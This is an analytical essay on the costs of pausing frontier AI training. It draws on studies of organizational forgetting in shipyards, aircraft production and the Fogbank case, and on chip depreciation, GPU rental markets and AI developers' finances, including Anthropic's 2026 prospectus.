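A team that stays together through a pause can still come back worse at its job. People get better at complicated work by doing it, which economists call learning by doing, and some of that improvement can fade when they stop. Organizational forgetting is the same loss across a whole organization. It happens when staff get out of practice or leave, and when nobody has written down what they knew.

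Economists have measured these effects mainly in factories, where they can count the hours of labor that go into each ship or aircraft. Nobody seems to have measured them in a frontier AI program. The findings of the factory studies differ widely, but they help explain why organizations lose know-how.

### A model of learning and forgetting

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright observed that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time total output doubled. Wright's rule counts a plane from ten years ago as the same amount of experience as a plane from last month. The forgetting model gives older experience less weight:

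K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

unit cost = A × K(t)^(−b)

K is the organization's stock of experience in month t, and q is its monthly output. The retention rate, λ, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. A is a constant, and b measures how strongly experience lowers cost. With b = 0.3, doubling experience cuts unit cost by 19 percent, which is close to Wright's figure.

During a halt q is zero, so after t months the stock has shrunk to λ^t of its old size. The first unit after the restart then costs λ^(−bt) times as much as the last one before the halt. Published studies give λ values of 0.96 and 0.75. With b = 0.3 and a twelve-month halt, the first value raises the cost by about 16 percent, while the second nearly triples it.

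### Estimates from ships and airliners

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated the low value in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They used monthly records from 16 American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo vessels of the Second World War, to relate each yard's output to its labor, equipment and past production. The λ that best fitted the data was about 0.75, which would leave a yard that stopped work with only 3 percent of its experience after a year.

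In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. The labor needed per plane fell to about a sixth of its initial level by the 112th plane, then rose again, even though Lockheed was using the same plants and much the same process. An ordinary learning curve fits the data well for the first 112 planes but badly for the full series. Allowing for forgetting accounted for about four-fifths of the variation that the ordinary curve left unexplained.

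Benkard's preferred estimate of λ was 0.96, meaning that 96 percent of experience carries over from one month to the next and 61 percent remains after a year's halt. Benkard also found that experience lowers cost more than in Wright's rule, with an exponent b of 0.63. On those figures, a year's halt raises unit cost by 36 percent.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated forgetting using better data, built from original records in the National Archives. The new estimates were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes a summary by the economist César Hidalgo that puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month, still far below the 15 to 25 percent that Hidalgo attributes to the 1990 study.

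Two studies of the same ships produced different estimates of λ, one of 0.75 and one that might be 1. One reason is that steady production hides forgetting. Benkard notes that the same data could fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. Only changes in output can distinguish the two, and output usually changes for reasons that also affect cost. A yard that switches to a different kind of ship, for example, may look as if it has forgotten how to build the old one. Thompson had records that could be used to adjust for such changes.

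Measures of learning can also be wrong. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker had risen substantially, but the yard had also added a lot of equipment and let quality slip, making its ships more likely to develop dangerous fractures. If experience explains less of the improvement than economists thought, losing it also does less harm.

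The TriStar estimate also has critics. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had analyzed costs at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. The three found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. They then modeled production with parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft included, and these factors explained much of what Benkard had attributed to forgetting. However, they had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and had to use a substitute measure.

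A strike is also a mild interruption. Supervisors and managers kept working on the line, and the strikers came back to their own jobs. Lockheed, by contrast, laid people off when it cut production and often could not rehire them. Its union contract let senior workers claim vacancies, so one opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Quite possibly, organizations forget little when the same people return to the same posts and a good deal otherwise.

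The table applies the range of estimates to a one-year halt, with b = 0.3 throughout. It assumes that the program had long worked at a steady rate before the halt and returns to that rate immediately afterward.

| Monthly retention (λ) | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost at restart | Months until cost is within 5% of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 3% | 182% | 7 |
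| 0.94 (Thompson, high end of Hidalgo's range) | 48% | 25% | 21 |
| 0.96 (Benkard) | 61% | 16% | 24 |
| 1 (Thompson, lowest estimate) | 100% | None | 0 |

The last column shows that, among programs that lose any know-how, the one that loses the most recovers soonest. A program with a low λ relies mainly on experience from the past few months, which a few months of work can replace. At 0.96, the stock of experience took years to build, so rebuilding it also takes years. Over the whole recovery, extra spending totals a little over three months of normal production cost at either 0.75 or 0.96. The retention rate therefore has a large effect on how bad the first months are but little effect on total extra spending.

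None of these studies observed a factory that shut down for a year and reopened. The figures extend a monthly rate, estimated from busy and slack periods, to a complete stop. The actual loss could be greater if the last few people who understand a process all leave, because the model cannot represent a process that nobody can perform.

### Where a factory keeps its experience

How much know-how a pause destroys also depends on whether that know-how is in people's heads or in their equipment and routines. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) studied this question in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* by following nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned model and a new production process. In the first eight weeks, defects fell more than 80 percent from about 70 per car.

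The plant then added a second shift, whose workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week. Almost from the start, they made fewer defects than the first shift. Absences also had little effect on quality. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organization, not in particular workers.

This is encouraging for anyone planning a pause, but a team that reopens an empty plant lacks two advantages the second shift had. The second shift joined a running factory, where it could see the work done properly, and the managers who had fixed the early problems were still there.

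Ambulance crews depend much more on individual skill. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tracked individual paramedics through records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. This let them separate the skill that paramedics lost through lack of practice from the experience that companies lost when paramedics left. Staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as lack of practice. If the same ratio held at an AI developer, persuading everyone to stay would prevent about two-thirds of the forgetting.

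The remaining third would need a different remedy. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) describes an experiment in which paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then returned up to 114 days later. The amount they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. Refresher work reduces this kind of forgetting, which paid leave does not, and David and Brachet suggest shorter periods of inactivity for the same reason.

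### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons program offers an example of work that actually stopped. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that US submarines carry on Trident missiles. Its purpose is secret, but *Mother Jones*, in a passage that Phipps (2009) reproduced, cited outside experts who think the material is a kind of exploding foam between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb.

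A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until the end of the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. It considered a substitute but could not be sure it would work without nuclear tests, which the United States had given up in 1992. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, the NNSA was also confident it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before.

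It could not. The GAO reported in March 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to carry it out had retired or left. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, reported a resulting delay of at least a year and a cost of $69 million.

Missing records and staff were only part of the trouble. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, reports that engineers worked out the old process and followed it in a new facility, but the product still came out wrong. They eventually found that modern purification was removing an impurity that the old supply of one ingredient had contained, and the material didn't form properly without it. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they had never recorded it or tried to control it.

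Nobody knew the fact, so neither better records nor keeping the old staff would have preserved it. Continuous production might have revealed it, because if batches start failing after the supply of an ingredient changes at a running plant, engineers have one recent change to investigate. After a gap of almost twenty years, the NNSA had a new building, new equipment, new suppliers and new staff, any of which could have been the cause.

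The loss was not permanent. In 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted the NNSA's statement that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The agency also denied that Fogbank had caused the delays in delivering finished warheads then in the news. Its engineers had a great advantage because they could compare their Fogbank with the original material in existing warheads.

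Some people had an interest in exaggerating the problem. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that advocates of entirely new warheads cited the loss of Fogbank as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained forever. The group thought the agency had only needed to make production a priority. Claims about what a pause in AI would destroy deserve some of the same suspicion when they come from companies that don't want to pause.

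### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that their documents do not fully record. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers need this knowledge as well as physics. They were responding to the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is public.

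Weapons designers said in interviews that they relied heavily on judgment. Computer programs could predict only approximately how a new design would behave, and designers learned from nuclear tests how far to trust the programs. Newcomers took years to acquire this judgment, mostly by working beside people who had it. If design work stopped for so long that nobody passed the skill on, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent them, at least in part.

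The history of nuclear weapons gives the argument some support. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of that bomb from spies but didn't test its own until 1949. Britain, several of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. If written information were enough, both countries should have been faster than Los Alamos.

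One good objection is that both countries spent much of that time building the industry to produce plutonium, which is slow however much the designers know. Another comes from an experiment the Livermore laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967, in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public sources to design a bomb that the laboratory considered credible. They never had to build it, though, and tacit knowledge should matter most during building. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that reinvention would probably be easier than invention, since people would know that a bomb was possible and would have better computers.

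The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 partly tested the argument, because new designers could no longer learn from explosions. More than thirty years later, the laboratories still vouch for the warheads. But they kept their staff and spent heavily on simulations and non-nuclear experiments that gave newcomers something to practice on. They also still worry about losing knowledge, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to capturing and passing on what its people know.

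MacKenzie and Spinardi were considering a halt that outlasts a generation of designers. After a pause of a year or two, most of the experts would still be alive and reachable, so their argument implies a slow restart more than lost know-how.

### How an AI developer holds its know-how

A training run leaves a far more complete record than a chemical plant does. The developer has the code, every past version of it, the settings, the training data, measurements from each step and a series of checkpoints. Much of this is recorded automatically, so it includes things that nobody thought important. If a model turned out well because of a quirk in how someone filtered the data, the filter is still in the files. Unlike the Fogbank engineers, a team could rerun everything unchanged and get the benefit without knowing why.

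However, they would have to rerun it *unchanged*. After a year's pause, a developer may have new chips and newer versions of the software. Training also depends on things outside the files, such as live websites the model uses and contractors who rate its answers. Several of these could change during a pause, and the team, like the NNSA, would then not know which change was to blame. Saved checkpoints would at least give engineers a working model to compare with, as the old warheads did.

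Written records are least complete on what to do when a training run goes wrong. Meta published the logbook of the engineers who trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022. Over about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. When the training became unstable, they went back to earlier checkpoints, lowered the learning rate and tried other changes, not all of which helped. A newcomer can read what they did on a given night, but it is harder to learn from a logbook when a worrying training curve is best left alone.

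Sometimes engineers have a fix that works but no theory to write down. When PaLM's errors jumped suddenly during training, Google's engineers skipped some of the data. To check whether those data were to blame, they fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint, and no jump occurred. The jumps came from particular combinations of data and model state that the engineers could not predict. They could pass on their remedy as a recipe, but it takes experience to know when a recipe no longer applies.

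Poor judgment costs the most on the largest training runs. If a cluster has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a day spent pursuing the wrong explanation for a problem wastes $4.8 million. A team that is out of practice might waste several weeks this way in its first year back. The loss would be significant, but far too small to prevent a company that can afford such a cluster from restarting.

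A developer could test its records before it needs them by asking a few engineers who had not worked on an old model to reproduce a small version of it from the files alone. Wherever they had to ask someone for help, the records would have a gap. Small runs like this would also keep people in practice during a pause, if the terms of the pause allowed them.

Know-how fades less when AI agents do the engineering, and they now do a large part of it. An agent's skill is stored in its weights, so it isn't lost through disuse or staff departures. Agents also produce long written records of what they tried, which a company can keep at little cost. A developer that saves the weights and the records has a retention rate close to 1 for the work that agents can do alone.

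People who work with AI agents may be learning less, since someone who approves an agent's code gets less practice than someone who writes it. A company could end up with a few senior staff who understand its training system in depth and a larger number who know how to ask an agent about it. It would hardly notice this weakness while the agents were running. A pause could expose it if the agents were stopped too, as they partly were under OpenAI's first restrictions after the Hugging Face attack. During a year of such restrictions, staff would have to rely on older models and their own memories. If investigators then decided that the newer models could not be trusted, the developer would be unable to use the know-how preserved in them.

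### Know-how that would have gone out of date

Lockheed made nearly the same aircraft for fourteen years, so experience from the first year could still be useful in the last. AI developers change their methods much faster, so some of what a team forgets during a pause is knowledge it would have discarded anyway.

Even small changes to a product can make experience less useful. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, only about 70 percent of its existing experience carried over, by Benkard's estimate, and the first plane of the new type took about 25 percent more labor than another of the old type would have. The car plant had a similar setback each time it added a variant. A new generation of AI models may differ from the last more than the shorter TriStar differed from the original. If so, developers relearn part of their work with every generation, even without a pause,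 and rely mostly on recent experience. After a pause, they would have a rough restart but recover fairly quickly, as in the first row of the table.

Knowledge goes out of date at different speeds. The best settings for last year's model may be useless on this year's. Skills such as the habit of testing one change at a time, or a feel for which small experiments predict the results of large ones, can last through many generations of models but are the hardest to write down.

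Forgetting methods is a greater loss in a joint pause that stops research as well as training than in a unilateral pause. New research makes old methods obsolete, and little of it appears during such a joint pause. The old methods would still be the best available when work resumed, so a team that had forgotten them would feel the full loss. In a unilateral pause, rivals keep improving their methods, so the returning developer loses less by forgetting its own. It has to learn the new ones instead, from whatever its rivals have published and from anyone it can hire away from them.

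## Chips and data centers that sit idle

A developer's chips go out of date during a pause, much as its methods do. Chips are also among its largest expenses, so one objection to pausing is that billions of dollars' worth of equipment would lose value while sitting idle.

### Three ways a chip loses value

Accounting depreciation, loss of market value and physical wear are easy to confuse. Depreciation spreads the price of a chip over its useful life, the number of years its owner expects to use it. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, calculates that $1 billion of AI servers adds $333 million a year to a company's reported expenses over a three-year life, but $167 million over a six-year life. The company has paid $1 billion in both cases. Market value is what a buyer would pay for the chip today, which usually falls when better chips arrive. Wear is damage from heat, age and use.

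Chips depreciate and lose market value whether or not they are in use, so a pause doesn't cause those losses. It does waste the work the chips could have done in the meantime. Their owner could recover that work later only if sitting idle kept the chips useful for longer, and it probably doesn't, because owners seldom run chips until they break. Google's cloud service retired one type of Nvidia chip nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired another after eight. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that both types still worked when they were retired.

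Chips rarely break. Zeoli cites records from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, whose operators had to replace only six of 1,056 chips. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and 0.82 percent for the newer H100. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of two and a half years of Delta's error logs, reports serious memory faults on fewer than 1 percent of the older chips, mostly while operators were still testing the machine. It also reports 31 errors in which a chip lost contact with its server, a fault that repeated heating and cooling can cause.

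Switching a whole cluster off and on again adds to that strain, so engineers would be wise to test the chips before starting a large run. But Delta was in use throughout, so its logs contain no evidence about how chips perform after years in storage.

### What an idle day costs

A simple estimate spreads the price of the hardware evenly over its useful life:

daily idle loss = price ÷ (365 × useful life in years)

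Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, including their share of the servers and network, for a total of $4 billion. If the hardware lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $2.2 million, and 60 days waste about $130 million. The owner also has to pay interest and keep the site open.

Interest at 8 percent adds $0.9 million a day. Zeoli puts the cost of data center space at $0.36 per chip per hour, which adds another $0.9 million. The table excludes electricity, which costs much less. At Zeoli's figure of $0.05 per chip per hour, 100,000 working chips use $120,000 of electricity a day, and idle chips use only part of that.

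| Useful life | Idle loss per day | Idle loss in 60 days | 60 days with interest and space | One year with interest and space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.7 million | $219 million | $324 million | $2.0 billion |
| 5 years | $2.2 million | $132 million | $236 million | $1.4 billion |
| 6 years | $1.8 million | $110 million | $214 million | $1.3 billion |

The largest companies could easily absorb a 60-day loss. Microsoft (2026) reported capital spending of $41 billion for the three months to June, or about $450 million a day. Idling this cluster for 60 days would cost about as much as half a day of that spending. Idling it for a year would be much harder to ignore, because it would cost more than a third of the cluster's price.

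The formula probably understates the loss for new chips, because they earn most of their money early. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000 and rented out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, the chip earns $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, but only about $12,000 a year from the fourth year on. The owner of 100,000 such chips would lose about $8.9 million in earnings for each idle day in the first year, four times the formula's figure, and about $3.3 million a day from the fourth year on. Rents in 2023 were unusually high, so the gap may be smaller for other chips. Still, a governing body that can choose when to pause will lose less money if the hardware is a few years old.

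### The dispute over useful lives

Investors disagree about which row of the table is realistic. According to Sean, Alphabet generally uses a useful life of six years for its servers in its accounts, as does CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Meta uses up to five and a half years, and Microsoft between two and six.

Amazon also depreciates most servers over six years, but in January 2025 it shortened that to five for some of them because AI technology was changing faster. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter, according to a company filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta lengthened the depreciation period for its servers on the same day as Amazon's change, which reduced Meta's depreciation by $2.9 billion.

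The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that companies need to replace AI hardware every two or three years. He estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supports useful lives of four to six years, according to the National Law Review. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument to Burry's, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and financing.

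That is a reasonable test for someone deciding whether to buy a chip. Someone who already owns one should keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because the money spent on buying it is gone. Zeoli reports that an A100 still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, six years after its launch, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. CoreWeave has rented out some of its A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

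Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips in working order don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off. But the cost of a pause depends on the narrower question of whether the chips could have done something useful during it, and the rents suggest that even six-year-old chips could.

Much of that useful work is inference. SiliconANGLE rejects useful lives of two or three years, arguing that today's training hardware will later run finished models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for cheap open-weight models gives older chips work they would otherwise lack. A program allowed only to train models can't use its chips for inference. The three-year row probably suits it best, because its chips will become too slow for frontier training long before they stop working.

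### What chips rented for in 2026

Rents for the H100 fell for two years and then partly recovered. According to Zeoli, they were above $8 an hour in mid-2023. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to soaring use of Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital.

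The H100's hourly rent rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in early September, while OpenAI still had some training on hold, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). One developer's partial pause evidently did little to ease the shortage. However, measures of the rent can differ widely. For one week in October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 and a transaction price of $2.74.

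The median advertised rent for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the rent for the newest more than doubled to $5.45, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The mix of listings also changed, which may explain part of the difference.

Over the longer run, better chips push down the value of old ones. Microsoft said in July 2026 that its own Maia 200 chip delivered 30 percent more performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that performance per dollar in AI hardware rises by about 30 percent a year. If chip rents had followed that trend, they would have fallen by almost a quarter each year. In 2026, however, demand grew quickly enough to reverse the fall in H100 rents.

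A developer that idled its H100s from October 2025 to March 2026 would have returned to chips that could earn 38 percent more per hour, but it would still have lost five months of computing time.

### Moving chips to inference

A pause in training leaves chips idle only if their owner has no other use for them, and OpenAI had plenty of other uses. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan to protect capacity for existing customers who were using Astra. It is unclear whether OpenAI moved any chips from halted training jobs to customers, but customers were waiting for them. Microsoft also said that it quickly sold any capacity its engineers freed up.

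New subscriptions alone might not put a whole cluster to use. At $2.75 an hour, a chip rents for about $2,000 a month, so a developer would need ten $200 subscribers per chip to earn as much. For 100,000 chips, that means a million new subscribers, which is a lot to gain in a 60-day pause. Renting the chips to other companies would be quicker, but in a unilateral pause the most likely customer might be a rival that wants to train on them.

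A joint pause would make it harder to find other work for the chips, because all the leading developers would be looking for it at once. If half of their chips had been training models, moving those chips to inference would double the supply available to customers. Rental prices would probably fall sharply, and some of the older chips might not be worth running.

Moving chips to inference also makes restarting harder. Once customers depend on the chips, the developer has to turn some customers away or find more hardware before it can resume training. If it rents chips out on a one-year contract in the tenth month of a twelve-month pause, it won't get them back until about ten months after the pause ends. It could insist on monthly contracts, but tenants would probably pay less.

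If its member states allowed a joint lab only to train models, it would have none of these options. It could run safety experiments if the pause permitted them, but those might need only a fraction of the chips. Based on the three-year row, idling the example cluster would cost the members about $2 billion a year. The members would therefore have a strong reason to keep a pause short, or to allow some inference in the treaty, such as running existing models for public research. Idling the chips would do little to stop the lab from restarting, because they would still work when the members voted to resume.

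### Places in the queue

A developer can switch idle chips back on, but if it cancels an order for new ones, it may not be able to get back its place in the queue. In a shortage, the chipmaker can give the slot to another customer, and the developer has to start again at the back.

Rented chips carry the same risk. In spring 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and companies that already had some kept it even as prices rose, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. Suppose a developer had given up 100,000 rented H100s in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour each, and rented the same number again in March at $2.35. It would have saved about $620 million in rent during the pause, then paid about $570 million more over the following year than at the old rate, assuming it could find 100,000 chips to rent. A developer that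 did the same in 2024, when rents were falling, would have saved rent during the pause and paid a lower rate afterward.

Power takes longer to replace than chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that chips have relatively short lead times and the company could slow its purchases or delay construction if demand weakened. Microsoft can largely decide to slow down on its own, but a company that wants to speed up again may need a new grid connection, which depends on the local utility. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, said that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection.

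A developer that gives up a powered site during a one-year pause could be without a replacement for years afterward. The building itself loses little during the pause. Microsoft now expects its data centers to last 25 years, up from 15, so an idle year uses up about 4 percent of a building's life.

Keeping an idle site is expensive. Under terms that Ohio's utility regulator approved in 2025, large new data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Leases also continue during a pause, and the developer must meet all these commitments even if its investors lose patience. If a lease expires during the pause, the developer has to decide whether to renew it without knowing when training will resume. A landlord with other tenants waiting is unlikely to hold the space for free.

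A pause agreement could reduce these losses by letting participants keep taking deliveries, renewing leases and holding their places in the queue for power. But this would also let them stockpile computing power, which could speed up progress after the pause more than the agreement's supporters would like.

### Hardware bought after a long pause

Newer hardware might make up for some of the lost time. If performance per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, a run that takes 90 days on the old cluster would take 69 days on one bought a year later for the same price, and 53 days on one bought two years later.

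A new cluster makes the run shorter but doesn't necessarily make it finish sooner. If delivery and installation take six months, a developer that waits for a two-year pause to end before ordering would finish its first run almost eight months after the pause, when it could have finished in three on the old chips. The new cluster helps with the first run only if it is ready when the pause ends, so the developer would have to order it during the pause and guess when the pause will end.

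A shortage can also cancel out the gains in performance per dollar. Microsoft reported rising component prices in 2026, and a developer that buys in such a market may get little more for its money than a year earlier. Rajgopal points out that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. Engineers would also have to adapt their training software when they were already out of practice.

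Most developers could restart fastest by using their old chips and adding new ones as they arrive. Selling the old chips early in a pause would save on storage and interest, but it would rule out this option and could be an expensive mistake.

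## Investors and governments that withdraw

A developer that idles its chips still has to pay for the data center, the power it reserved and the people it wants to keep. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay these bills partly from sales and partly with money from investors. A joint lab would depend on its member states' budgets. Investors and governments periodically decide whether to supply more money, and a pause may give them a reason to refuse.

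Investors buy into AI companies because they expect revenue to grow, and much of that growth comes from new models. Companies that have borrowed money still owe interest during a pause, and some loans let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower's income drops too low. Governments usually approve funding one year at a time, so a lab they fund that paused for two years would face at least one budget vote with little progress to show.

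A company that pauses training still has revenue from its existing models, as OpenAI did in 2026. But this revenue may fall short of the payments the company agreed to when it expected to grow.

### How long the money lasts

A developer's runway is the time it can keep going without new funding:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly fixed payments − monthly revenue)

If a developer's revenue covers the payments it can't avoid during a pause, its cash won't run out. A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in cash, $4 billion a month in unavoidable payments, and $2.5 billion a month in revenue from existing models would fall short by $1.5 billion a month, so its cash would last 20 months.

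If customers start moving to better models and revenue falls by 5 percent a month, the shortfall grows every month and the developer runs out of cash after about 14 months. Total revenue over t months is $2.5 billion × (1 − 0.95^t) ÷ 0.05, and the cash runs out when total payments exceed that sum plus the original $30 billion.

| Invented case | Runway |
|---|---|
| Steady revenue | 20 months |
| Revenue falls 5% a month | 14 months |
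| Revenue falls 10% a month | 12 months |
| Steady revenue, but payments rise 3% a month | 13 months |
| No revenue | 7.5 months |

The fourth case may be the most realistic for an AI developer, because developers sign contracts for computing capacity that suppliers have not built yet, and the payments rise as the capacity arrives. A developer could therefore get into financial trouble during a pause even if it kept all its customers.

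The hypothetical developer would also face financial pressure before it ran out of cash. With revenue falling 5 percent a month, it would end a twelve-month pause with enough cash for about two more months. It would have to persuade investors to put in more money before it had a new model to sell, and it might be tempted to restart before it had met the safety conditions.

### What Anthropic told its investors

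Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute.

Other readers counted the commitments differently. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the total at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. Anthropic later gave its own total, which was $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion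 before the end of 2030.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a pause held revenue at that level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, which would nearly cover the first year's commitments. But the commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and over the whole period to 2030 they would exceed that revenue by about $163 billion, before salaries and other costs.

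That is more than the $131 billion Anthropic had when it filed, but the company has since raised more. It sold shares to the public in November for about $93.5 billion before fees, though the prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of them (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold shares privately. On these rough figures, Anthropic could get through a pause of a year or two without new funding, as long as its customers stayed.

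About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or cancel with little or no notice, Kahn reports. But Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud capacity whether or not it uses it (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so construction delays would postpone some of the bills. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

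Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals. Revenue still grew quickly, so a developer whose models fall slightly behind doesn't necessarily lose its customers. A year without a new model would put the developer much further behind, unless its rivals had stopped too.

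A pause would also save money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. It ran an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. To the extent that this capacity was for training, a pause would let Anthropic stop renewing those contracts, and it might look more profitable for a few months.

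EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft of the weights, and that safety measures might affect revenue growth. However, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as intending to slow frontier development only alongside the rest of the industry. Investors who bought the shares accepted the risk of delays and perhaps of a joint pause, but they had little reason to expect a long unilateral one.

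If Anthropic paused, its shareholders could not easily vote the pause down. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its work affects. Shareholders could still sell, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff paid in shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

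### How investors responded to OpenAI's pauses

No investor or lender appears to have said publicly that either of OpenAI's pauses led it to change its plans, even though the company announced both publicly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was shifting resources toward safety. Condon reported that the September pause was open-ended when OpenAI announced it.

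On November 2, a month after the second pause ended, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the company had fallen short of its fundraising goals. The pauses don't explain the shortfall very well, because an investor worried mainly about the halt should have been reassured once training resumed. Doubts about OpenAI's revenue or valuation would have persisted, but investors could have had those doubts even if it had never paused.

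A company's revenue can disappoint investors even without a pause. According to Mowshowitz, prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue figure came out. He also judged that Anthropic had done worse that quarter than OpenAI. OpenAI had training on hold for part of the same quarter, but its two short pauses evidently did not stop it from competing for customers.

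Investors also seem willing to put up with talk of slowing down. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suggested a slowdown, on the condition that its peers agreed, days after it first filed confidentially to sell shares. Five months later, investors bought its shares in enormous quantities. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real pause, because they may have thought Anthropic's peers would never agree.

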